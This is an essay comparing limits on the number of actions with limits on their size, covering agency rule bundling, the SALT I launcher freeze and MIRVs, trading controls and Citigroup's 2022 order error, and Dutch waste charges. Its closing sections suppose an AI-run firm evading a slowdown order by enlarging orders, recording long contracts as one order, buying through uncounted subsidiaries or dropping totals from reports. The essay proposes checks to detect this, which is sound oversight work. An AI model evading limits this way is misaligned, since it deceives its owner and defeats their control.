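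The risk of combining provisions into one rule depends on whether a court can sever the unlawful ones. Suppose ten provisions each have an independent 5% chance of being unlawful, and someone challenges all of them. If they are in ten separate rules, the court strikes down an average of 0.5 provisions and the sound ones survive. If they are in one rule, there is a 40% chance that at least one is unlawful. A court that vacates the whole rule whenever that happens also strikes down sound provisions, an average of 3.5 across all cases, but it strikes down none if it can sever the unlawful ones. In practice, people challenge only a small share of rules, and a court may leave a faulty rule in force while the agency repairs it.

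OMB's guidance may increase this risk. It tells agencies to bundle only provisions that belong together, and a court may find those provisions hard to separate.

An agency can reduce the risk of losing a whole programme in court by splitting it into separate rules. When opponents challenged the EPA's four greenhouse gas rules, they asked for the same judges to hear all the cases. Nou and Stiglitz suggest the opponents hoped that the legally weaker permit rules would lead the judges to reject the finding that carbon dioxide is dangerous as well. The EPA wanted the cases on that finding and the car rule heard separately from those on the permit rules, probably so that part of its programme could survive if one group of judges ruled against it.

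### A rule for 428 substances

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule in Sohoni's example, the Air Contaminants Standard, in 1989. It limited workers' exposure to 428 substances, from sulfur dioxide to wood dust. OSHA opened in 1971 and, after adopting an initial set of existing federal standards, had regulated only 24 toxic substances, one at a time. At that pace, regulating 428 would have taken about 300 years. The head of the agency said the combined rule would achieve 20 years of progress in a relatively short time.

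The public had 47 days to comment, or about one day for every nine substances, followed by 13 days of hearings. Industry groups complained that they could not raise all their concerns in that time. The court that heard the case dismissed this objection, but in 1992 it vacated the rule because OSHA had not made a separate scientific case for the health risk of each substance. The judges acknowledged that a single rule might have been "the only practical way" to make a badly needed revision.

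The court discussed only some of the 428 substances, as examples of a fault it found throughout the rule. Some of the limits may well have been justified, but the court found OSHA's explanations too thin to tell which. Bundling made this problem more likely, because OSHA had to spread its evidence and explanations over hundreds of substances. OSHA later tried a smaller bundle of twenty, but Nou and Stiglitz report that it has not been able to establish new limits for the individual substances. Regulating one substance at a time would have covered far fewer of them, but losing one case would not have removed the limits on all the others.

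### When Congress rejects a rule

Congress can also cancel a recent final rule under the Congressional Review Act. Both houses must pass a resolution of disapproval, which takes effect if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. The Act prescribes the resolution's wording, which applies to the whole rule, and members can't amend it to spare some provisions. Afterwards the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. The broader the cancelled rule, the more subjects this ban may affect.

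Congress has 60 days after it receives a rule to use the Act's fast procedure. Rules from a president's last months are therefore most at risk, because the next president and Congress may oppose them. Before 2017, Congress had used the Act only once, in 2001, to cancel an OSHA standard on workplace injuries from strain and repetitive movement. In the first years of Trump's presidency, it cancelled 15 rules from President Barack Obama's last year.

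An agency that fears Congress will cancel a rule can put a controversial provision in a separate rule, so that the other provisions survive. It can also combine the controversial provision with popular ones, in the hope that Congress will accept the whole rule. The data show little sign of either. Final rules from the last months before a new president took office listed 4.7 subjects on average, compared with 4.9 in the same months a year earlier, and the difference could be due to chance.

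If neither a court nor Congress removes a mistaken provision, the agency can amend it through another round of notice and comment. Under the 2025 order, a significant amendment that raises costs counts as a new regulatory action and requires ten repeals, unless OIRA grants an exemption. An amendment that lowers costs counts as a repeal, which the agency can use toward the ten it needs for a new action.

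### Limits on bundling, and reasons to allow it

Nou and Stiglitz consider several ways to control bundling. Many state constitutions allow only one subject in each bill, and Congress, the president or the courts could apply a similar rule to agencies. But a subject is hard to define. The judges in the OSHA case saw 428 unrelated limits, while OSHA might have said that its rule had one subject, air contaminants. Agencies could instead have to explain why the provisions of a rule belong together, which OMB's guidance already requires in effect.

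A line-item veto lets an official remove single provisions. OIRA already has a similar power, because it can cross out parts of a draft rule. But agencies sometimes add provisions they are willing to give up to protect the ones they care about. Most studies of state line-item vetoes find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions, such as when different parties control the legislature and the governor's office. Congress could also amend the Congressional Review Act so that it could cancel a single provision and keep the rest of the rule.

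Courts can refuse to uphold a bundle if the agency doesn't justify it properly. Nou and Stiglitz want judges to use this power sparingly, because agencies usually know better than judges how their provisions affect each other. Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so an agency can't add a subject that the public had no fair chance to comment on. In practice, this requirement restricts agencies only slightly.

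Nou and Stiglitz want more evidence on the effects of bundling before anyone adopts such limits, because bundling can also help the people a rule applies to. In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services combined four medical privacy rules into one so that organizations would have to do some of the compliance work fewer times. A business that has to buy new equipment may also prefer to learn all the requirements at once.

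Some decisions are also better made together. Under one federal rule, the government promised landowners that they would face no further costs or restrictions if they followed an approved plan to protect wildlife habitat. A later rule allowed the government to withdraw that promise in some circumstances. In 2003, a federal district court told the government to consider the two rules jointly because they were so closely connected, and the agencies then asked for comments on both at once. An appeals court later set the decision aside because the dispute had become moot. But the promise's value to a landowner depended on when the government could withdraw it, and a strict limit of one subject per rule might have prevented the agencies from considering the two questions together.

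## The 1972 limit on missile launchers

US President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). For five years, it froze the number of each country's launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. It did not limit how many nuclear warheads each missile could carry.

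### What the agreement froze

Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the official text with a US commentary. Under that text, neither country could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
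|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The agreement restricted size in two ways. Neither country could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, though the two never agreed on what a heavy missile was. Neither could increase the dimensions of a silo by more than 10 to 15%. A silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would have 52% more volume. The agreement did not cover bombers or mobile ICBMs, and it let both countries modernize their missiles.

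Launchers were the easiest thing to count. Each country had to use its own satellites and similar means to check the other's compliance, without sending inspectors. A satellite photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

### One missile, several targets

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. Some later ones carried several that came down close together, which Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* compares to pellets from a shotgun. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can instead hit targets far apart. After the main rocket burns out, a small vehicle with its own engine and guidance system carries the warheads through space. It releases them one at a time, adjusting its course before each release.

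Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987* estimates how many launchers and warheads each country had at the end of each year. The table combines its figures for land and submarine missiles and leaves out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
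| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 2,380 | 9,582 |

Between 1969 and 1977, the United States quadrupled its missile warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads in 1974, and by 1987 it had an average of four warheads per launcher. The Soviet figures are less certain because they depend on assumptions about how many warheads each type of missile carried.

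The number of warheads is only one measure of total force. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) lists the American Minuteman II with one warhead of more than a megaton, while the Minuteman III could carry three of 170 kilotons each. The newer missile could hit three times as many targets with less than half the explosive power, so a cap on total megatons would have allowed the change. Such a cap would also have undercounted the destruction from several smaller warheads, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield. Three equal warheads with the same combined yield as one large warhead destroy about 44% more area.

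### Why several warheads reward striking first

Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, all in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo in case one fails. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can target only 500 silos before it runs out of missiles, and its enemy still has at least 500 left.

If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos using 667 missiles. It still has 333 of its 1,000 missiles, and its enemy has none left if every pair of warheads destroys its silo.

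If each missile carries m warheads and the attacker aims k at each silo, one missile can destroy m/k enemy missiles, which carry m²/k warheads. With k = 2, going from one warhead per missile to three raises the number of enemy warheads that one missile can destroy from 0.5 to 4.5. Each missile becomes a greater threat, because it can hit three times as many silos, and a more valuable target, because destroying it eliminates three warheads instead of one.

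The advantage of striking first comes from putting many warheads in few silos, not from the total number of warheads. If each country had 3,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would use all its missiles to cover 1,500 silos, and its enemy would still have 1,500 missiles. When missiles carry several warheads each (MIRVs), each government has a reason to strike before the other, even if neither wants a war.

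### Accuracy, submarines and warning

Two warheads don't always destroy a silo. If they succeed with probability D, the defender in the example keeps 3,000 × (1 − D) warheads when both sides have three per missile, and 1,000 − 500D when both have one. At D = 75%, the defender keeps 750 warheads with MIRVs and 625 without them. At 90%, it keeps 300 with MIRVs and 550 without. The two are equal at 80%, and below that MIRVs leave the defender with more warheads to strike back with. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, later gave this as one reason for building them. However, MIRVs also leave the attacker with 999 warheads, while in the single-warhead case it has none left.

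Soviet missiles were less accurate than the United States believed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared US intelligence estimates with documents kept by a Soviet official. Participants in the American debate of the late 1970s often assumed that as few as 210 Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry roughly two for every US silo. In 1981, US intelligence estimated that two Soviet warheads already had a 75 to 80% chance of destroying a silo. It had estimated that the newer missiles typically missed by 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached the capability estimated for 1981 in 1991.

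The example also leaves out submarines, which are hard to find at sea. They carried 69% of US missile warheads at the end of 1977, so an attacker who destroyed every US silo would still have faced heavy retaliation. The Soviet Union was more exposed because it kept most of its missile warheads on land and only 15 to 20% of its missile submarines at sea.

Finally, a country that detects an attack can launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, so that the warheads hit empty silos. The Soviet Union built radars and satellites partly for this purpose. But launching on warning protects the missiles by giving up the chance to wait and confirm the attack. The government has only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and it can't call the missiles back if the warning is false.

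### Would MIRVs have come anyway?

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks opened in November 1969. It put its first Minuteman IIIs on alert in August 1970 and sent the first submarine with MIRVed Poseidon missiles on patrol in March 1971. About 44% of the increase in US missile warheads between 1969 and 1977 had taken place by the end of 1972. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the freeze also did little to constrain the United States, which had not added to its missile force since 1967.

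One early reason for MIRVs was that a missile defence can intercept only a limited number of warheads at once, and the Soviet Union was building such a defence around Moscow. That reason became much weaker when the two leaders signed the Interim Agreement, because on the same day they signed a treaty limiting each country to two missile defence sites. Both countries continued with MIRVs anyway.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon gives two main reasons for the US programme. The Soviet force was growing by 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks, and the United States wanted to aim at Soviet weapons, which required many more warheads. Laird also wrote that MIRVs spared the country a costly expansion of its missile force when many members of Congress opposed defence spending. The cost of new missiles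 and silos was thus a reason to put more warheads on each missile even without a treaty.

The Soviet programme also began before the limit. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union started developing its first three types of MIRVed ICBM in 1969 and 1970. Soviet leaders debated the force in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which led to a plan for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. Norris and colleagues estimate that the total levelled off at about 6,400 in the mid-1980s. If the launcher freeze had led Soviet planners to add warheads they would not otherwise have built, the total should have exceeded the plan. This comparison is not conclusive, because they made the plan around the time of the talks and may already have expected a limit on launchers. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry and doubts that treaties did much to limit it.

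Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that the agreement spurred the arms race and led the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons. The title comes from Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, who argued in 1969 for a MIRV ban because leaving some weapons unlimited would only shift the race to them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

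The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, also concludes that arms racing was "exacerbated", because the agreements allowed modernization and did not limit MIRV technology. This explains how the race could continue, but does not show whether it was worse than it would have been without an agreement. Without one, the Soviet Union might have deployed MIRVs and kept building silos as well.

Given the dates, the freeze is unlikely to have caused either country to develop MIRVs. It probably influenced later decisions more, because once neither country could add silos, the main way left to expand a land-based force was to put more warheads on each missile. Not banning MIRVs therefore seems to have mattered more than limiting launchers.

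### The ban that nobody negotiated

Krepon writes that a ban on MIRV flight tests could have been monitored without inspectors. A committee of outside advisers told the Nixon administration the same thing. But Nixon wanted to keep the US lead, and in 1971 he told his military chiefs, "We are not gonna freeze ourselves." William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, though he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have won over both the Pentagon and the Soviet Union.

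Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. Krepon finds this disingenuous, because everyone involved in the decision knew warhead numbers would rise and silos would become more vulnerable. Smith's warning supports Krepon on this point.

The US commentary describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action to give time for further negotiations. But the Soviet Union tested and deployed its own MIRVs during the agreement's five-year term, so a ban on tests, which had been the easiest solution, could no longer keep them out of its arsenal.

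### Limits on warheads

The next agreements limited how many missiles could have MIRVs. In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each country. SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, kept this ceiling but also counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles toward it. Within that total, no more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 of those could be ICBMs. The treaty also directly limited how many warheads each missile could carry. An existing type of ICBM could not carry more warheads than its owner had already tested on it, a new type could carry at most ten, and a submarine missile at most 14.

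These limits were high enough for both countries to add warheads for years. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but the government observed its main limits for a time. Norris and Cochran report that in 1985 the government took a missile submarine out of service to stay below the MIRV ceiling.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, limited each country to 6,000 warheads. To make counting easier, negotiators assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. They also counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. The limit on warheads was therefore partly a limit on the number of bombers, and either country could have more than 6,000 actual weapons without breaking it.

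START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles and allowed them on submarines. This would have removed the most dangerous combination in the silo example, many warheads in a place the enemy can find. The treaty never took effect. Russia had made it conditional on the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and when the United States withdrew from that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

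The United States later made the change on its own, deciding in 2010 to leave only one warhead on each Minuteman III and finishing the removal of the others in 2014. An attacker who aims two warheads at such a missile uses two to destroy at most one. But the United States kept the missiles and stored many of the removed warheads, so it could put them back.

### Since New START expired

The last treaty to limit the two arsenals was New START, signed in 2010. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, lists three limits for each country: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The treaty thus combined a count cap with a volume cap. The warhead limit covered the actual number on each missile, which inspectors could check, but still counted each bomber as one warhead.

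Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Shortly before it expired, the US State Department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Russia had proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the proposal. His government also wants China to join any new agreement, but China has refused. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that would have ended in August.

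In November 2026, Trump, President Vladimir Putin and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, also from Sputnik. Such an agreement does not limit launchers or warheads.

To comply with New START, the United States disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines, though Russia never accepted this as a genuine reduction. The Navy began to reverse the change within days of the treaty's expiry by loading more missiles onto some submarines, Semafor reports.

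The Air Force says it is ready to add warheads to the Minuteman III if ordered, according to *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It could also make all 76 of its B-52H bombers nuclear-capable, including 30 that it had converted to carry only conventional weapons. In March 2026, it launched an unarmed Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*.

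If all 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs carried three warheads again, the United States would have 800 more warheads deployed without building a missile or a silo. Reaching that upper limit would require enough warheads and mountings of the right type. The work could take years, because crews have to refit the missiles one silo at a time. Between December 1979 and February 1983, the Air Force fitted 300 Minuteman IIIs with new re-entry vehicles, or about eight a month. At that rate, 400 would take a little over four years. Crews might work faster with stored warheads, because in 1979 the factories had only just begun to make the new ones. Bombers would probably take the least time, because crews can load them at their bases, while a submarine has to return to port first.

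## Limiting size as well as number, and checking that an organization has slowed

New START limited both launchers and the warheads on them. Financial regulators similarly limit both the number and size of orders in computerized trading, because a program can send an exchange one enormous order as easily as thousands of small ones, and either can disrupt prices within minutes.

### Limits on automated trading

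The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), also known as regulatory technical standard 6, sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 requires these firms to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Price collars block orders at abnormal prices. Maximum values and maximum volumes block orders that are unusually large in money or in number of shares. A message limit prevents a firm from submitting, changing or cancelling orders too many times. These limits apply separately, so an oversized order is blocked even if it is the firm's only one that day, and small, harmless orders still count toward the message limit.

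Article 15 has another cap, on how many times a program can repeat the same strategy. After a set number of executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also limit their overall market and credit risk, and count each order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Otherwise a fast program could send several more orders before the first one appeared in the total.

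Some legitimate trades exceed the limits, so a firm may release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must check the order, and a designated person must authorize it. Exchanges in Britain must also block unusually large orders, under *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook.

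The US market-access rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. A broker must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. This is a volume cap, since it applies to all the orders together. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that are too large, either singly or "over a short period of time". Suppose a broker allows $1 million per order and $5 million per minute. If a program sends twenty orders of $900,000 within a minute, each order is under the first limit, but the sixth takes the total over the second.

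The broker must control its financial limits directly instead of leaving them to the customer. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain that the rule covers orders typed by hand as well as automated ones. They add that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound".

Both sets of rules largely leave firms to choose the numbers. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, reports finding firms with unreasonable capital thresholds and daily limits, and firms that leave certain types of order out of their checks. Mondaq reported that the trading firm Knight Capital agreed in 2013 to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the US rule.

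### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,700, so the program prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in a basket of 349 orders, one for each stock. Because a data feed was down, the program used a price of −1 and showed the basket's value as −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead.

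The program had "soft" limits, which traders could override, and "hard" limits, which they couldn't. The hard limits were $2 billion or 200 million shares per stock. They stopped 58 orders totaling $248 billion. The other 291 orders were each within the limits, but together they came to $196 billion. A limit of $2 billion per order allows 349 orders to total as much as $698 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that a similar limit in London would have stopped the entire basket. A hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily trading would also have stopped it, but the firm applied that limit only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

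A single window listed 711 messages, with 18 visible at a time, and the trader could override all the soft-limit warnings with one click. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the messages concerned hard limits, so the click dismissed the other 646. The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no total, because of the missing data. The trader then clicked OK on a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

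An algorithm divided the order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The damage would probably have been far worse if the whole order had gone to the exchanges at once. The trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the order about 14 minutes after selling began. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. This was 0.3% of the original basket, but on average the algorithm had sold an amount equal to the intended total of $58 million about every 35 seconds. European share indices dropped for a few minutes, one of them by just over 4%, and the firm lost $48 million.

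Those 14 minutes were of little use to the staff who were supposed to monitor trading. The team on duty was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Automatic limits did more, suspending 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion. At least 226 of these suspensions came from limits on the rate of messages. These rate limits, a form of count cap, caught most of an oversized order, but only because the algorithm had cut it into many pieces. They would not have caught it if the firm had sent one huge order per stock.

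EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. This "kill functionality" can't take back shares a firm has already sold.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion per basket and lowered the limit per order to $250 million. The limit per order alone would still let a basket of 349 orders reach $87 billion. The basket limit is fairly loose, since a $58 million sale could be entered at 60 times its intended size and still pass. The PRA criticized the firm for testing its systems one by one without following an order through all of them.

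### Dutch charges by weight, bag and bin

What is counted affects how much people reduce the total. Charlottesville charged for each container, and households packed their containers fuller. Dutch municipalities have used several kinds of charge. *Environmental activism and dynamics of unit-based pricing systems* (Dijkgraaf and Gradus, 2008) estimated how much each kind reduced household waste compared with a flat rate, using data from nearly 500 municipalities for 1998 to 2005 and allowing for differences such as family size and population density.

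| What households pay for | Effect on total waste per person | Yearly administrative cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −32% | $26 |
| Each bag of unsorted or compostable waste | −31% | $12 |
| Each bag of unsorted waste only | −10% | $12 |
| Each emptying of the bin | −20% | $17 |
| Size of the bin | No significant effect | Not estimated |

A charge by weight applies directly to the total amount of waste. Charging per bag can work nearly as well because a bag is small, which limits how much a household can put into each unit it pays for. People still have a reason to stuff the bags, which makes them hard for collectors to handle, and Dijkgraaf and Gradus give this as one reason few municipalities introduced the system. A bin holds much more than a bag, so a household that pays per emptying can save money by waiting until the bin is full. If it pays for the size of the bin instead,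 additional waste costs nothing as long as it fits.

When households paid for only some bags, they moved waste into the free bins. Where they paid for unsorted waste but not for compostable waste, unsorted waste was 52% lower and compostable waste 44% higher. The average Dutch resident produced 221 kilograms of unsorted waste a year, 112 of compostable waste and 99 of recyclable waste. At those averages, unsorted waste falls by 115 kilograms, while compostable waste rises by 49 and recycling by about 15. So more than half of the apparent reduction is waste that moved to a different bin. A municipality may welcome the shift, since it can compost or recycle that waste, but counting only paid bags would greatly overstate the fall in total waste.

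The near-tie between charging by weight and charging by the bag is uncertain, because only about seven municipalities charged for bags of both kinds of waste. Municipalities that introduced charges had about 6% less waste beforehand, perhaps because their residents cared more about the environment. Dijkgraaf and Gradus adjusted for this. Their earlier working paper, *Cost Savings of Unit-Based Pricing of Household Waste* (Dijkgraaf and Gradus, 2003), did not, and it estimated reductions of 38% for weight, 21% for both bags and emptyings, and 7% for bin size. The published version, *Cost savings in unit-based pricing of household waste* (Dijkgraaf and Gradus, 2004), reports that weight and bags performed equally well. In all three papers, charging by bin size did little. The data include the weight of waste but not the number of bags or emptyings, so they can't show an offset share.

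### A thousand purchase orders

Suppose an AI-run firm places 1,000 purchase orders a day, each for $1,000 of goods. Its owner tells it to slow down and place only 100 a day. The firm can obey by buying a tenth as much, by making every order ten times larger, or by doing something in between. The table shows two in-between cases. In one, half the orders stay at $1,000 and half grow to $10,000. In the other, 99 orders stay at $1,000 and one grows to $451,000.

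The waiting times are calculated by assuming that the firm has a 1,000-minute working day, spends one minute on each $1,000 of goods, and can't be interrupted while it works on an order. Cancelling an order costs 10% of its value, and nobody can cancel part of an order.

| | Before | Real slowdown | Full consolidation | Even mixture | One giant order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a day | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
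| Total value | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Largest order | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $451,000 |
| Offset share | – | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average wait for a checkpoint | 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Longest wait | 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 hours 31 minutes |
| Cost of removing one wrong $1,000 item, on average | $100 | $100 | $1,000 | $918 | $37,000 |
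| Cost of cancelling the day's orders | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 |

An owner who looks only at the number of orders sees full compliance in every column after the first. The total value shows whether the firm is buying less, but it doesn't distinguish the two mixtures, which have the same total and the same offset share. In the second mixture, most of the day's spending depends on one order that the owner can't interrupt for seven and a half hours. The owner therefore needs to know the size of the largest order as well as the total.

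If the firm can place an order of any size in a few seconds, the waits almost disappear and the cost of cancelling matters more. If suppliers let the firm cancel single items for the usual 10% fee, removing a wrong item costs $100 whatever the size of the order.

The owner should take the totals from bank payments, contracts and deliveries instead of the firm's own list of orders. The firm could sign one contract for daily deliveries over the next year and record it as a single $1,000 order on the first day. It could also buy through a subsidiary that the owner doesn't count, much as Dutch households put more into the free bin. Prices and seasons also affect the totals. If the firm buys the same goods after a price rise, it will appear to have offset part of the cut. Counting units of goods as well as dollars would show that only the price had changed.

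### Limits that work together

A size limit alone would not slow the firm, because it could split its purchases into smaller orders, like the agent in AWS's example. With a limit of $1,000 per order, it could keep placing 1,000 orders a day, and with a limit of $500, it could place 2,000.

A limit of $100,000 a day cuts total spending, but the firm could still spend the full amount in one order. With an added limit of $1,000 per order, the firm would need at least 100 orders to spend it all, which gives people many chances to stop it. The owner could also set a limit of perhaps 200 orders a day to catch a program that places thousands of tiny ones. A limit of exactly 100 would be a poor choice, because the firm could then spend the full $100,000 only by making every order $1,000.

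The EU's procedure for blocked trades would also work for purchases that can't be divided, such as a $40,000 machine. A named person would approve that one purchase, and the ordinary limit would still apply to everything else. The limits should be kept where the firm can't change them, for example in the bank's payment system, just as a US broker has to keep its financial limits out of its customers' control.

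### New instructions at unannounced times

The owner can also test directly whether a throttle makes the firm easier to control. The trial needs simulated suppliers, or real ones that accept cancellations. It begins with two weeks of ordinary purchasing as a baseline. The owner then tells the firm to place at most 100 orders a day, without hinting that more instructions will follow.

Some days later, at a random minute, the owner tells the firm to switch its buying, for example from office furniture to laboratory equipment. The owner records how long the firm takes to stop buying furniture and how much more it buys before it stops. If the firm finishes any order it is working on, it would have bought an average of $1,000 of unwanted furniture before the throttle. After a real slowdown, the average falls to $100, because the firm is idle 90% of the time. After full consolidation, it rises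 to $10,000. The average is $5,050 with the even mixture and $203,500 with the giant order.

The reverse order comes later, also at a random time, and requires the firm to cancel all the furniture it has bought since the throttle order. If the redirect arrived after three days, cancelling costs about $30,000 after a real slowdown, $165,000 with either mixture and $300,000 after full consolidation. The owner also records how much the firm can't cancel because suppliers have delivered it or later purchases depend on it. For instance, the firm may have already bought laboratory equipment to fit on the desks.

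The times have to be unannounced because a firm that knew them could avoid having a large order under way then. They also have to vary. The giant order takes up 451 of the 1,000 minutes in a day, so a single redirect order has a 55% chance of missing it. With five redirect orders at independent random times, the chance that all five miss it is 5%.

Other firms in the trial should receive the same instructions to redirect and reverse, but no instruction to throttle, because a firm might be slow to change course anyway. A third group could have limits on the total and on the size of each order, as well as on the number of orders. If the first group does worse than the others and its orders have grown, the limit on the number of orders is the likely cause.

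There is little evidence yet on how a real AI-run firm would respond to being told to slow down. Lamb and colleagues' agents did put more calls into each step, but they had their budgets from the start and were given advice on batching. A briefing on algorithmic trading by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), touches on artificial intelligence, but it is guidance for supervisors. Neither source describes an AI-run organization that made its actions larger after someone told it to slow down.

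### Efficient batching or evasion?

If the firm's orders do grow, their contents may suggest why. Combining ten items from one supplier for one delivery date probably saves work. Saving work is a less likely reason for buying ten unrelated items from different suppliers through an agent so that they count as one order. It is also a good sign if the firm volunteers that total spending hasn't fallen, and a bad sign if it drops the total from reports that used to include it.

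The owner can learn more by explaining the purpose of the limit without changing it. If the firm was taking the number literally, its spending should fall once it learns that the owner wants it to buy less. If spending stays at $1 million a day, literal obedience is no longer a good explanation. The firm may be evading the limit, but it may also have contracts it can't leave, or believe that a separate instruction to keep the warehouse full takes priority. A fall in spending isn't conclusive either, because a firm that was evading the limit may stop when it suspects that the owner is checking.

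A mistake at Citigroup's London firm in May 2018 shows how innocent behaviour can look like evasion. According to the PRA, a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required the firm to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million per order, so a trading desk split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares.

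Only the larger of the two reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. The exchange had also rejected the matching sale, but the desk did not notice in time. The firm therefore bought 2,000,000 shares with no limit on price and sold none. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The firm's own review treated splitting the trade as normal and concluded that its software should have done it automatically, although someone looking only at the order sizes might think the desk had split it to get around a safety limit. The harm came from separating a purchase from a sale when the two were safe only together.

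### Reasons to count anyway

In the Netherlands, charging for waste by weight costs more than twice as much to administer as charging by the bag, because each collection vehicle has to weigh the bins and identify their owners. In *Efficiency Effects of Unit-Based Pricing Systems and Institutional Choices of Waste Collection* (2014), Dijkgraaf and Gradus compared the overall costs of waste collection and preferred charging per bag or per emptying, with lower administrative costs one of the main reasons. A municipality may reasonably accept somewhat fuller bags if measuring the weight costs more than it saves.

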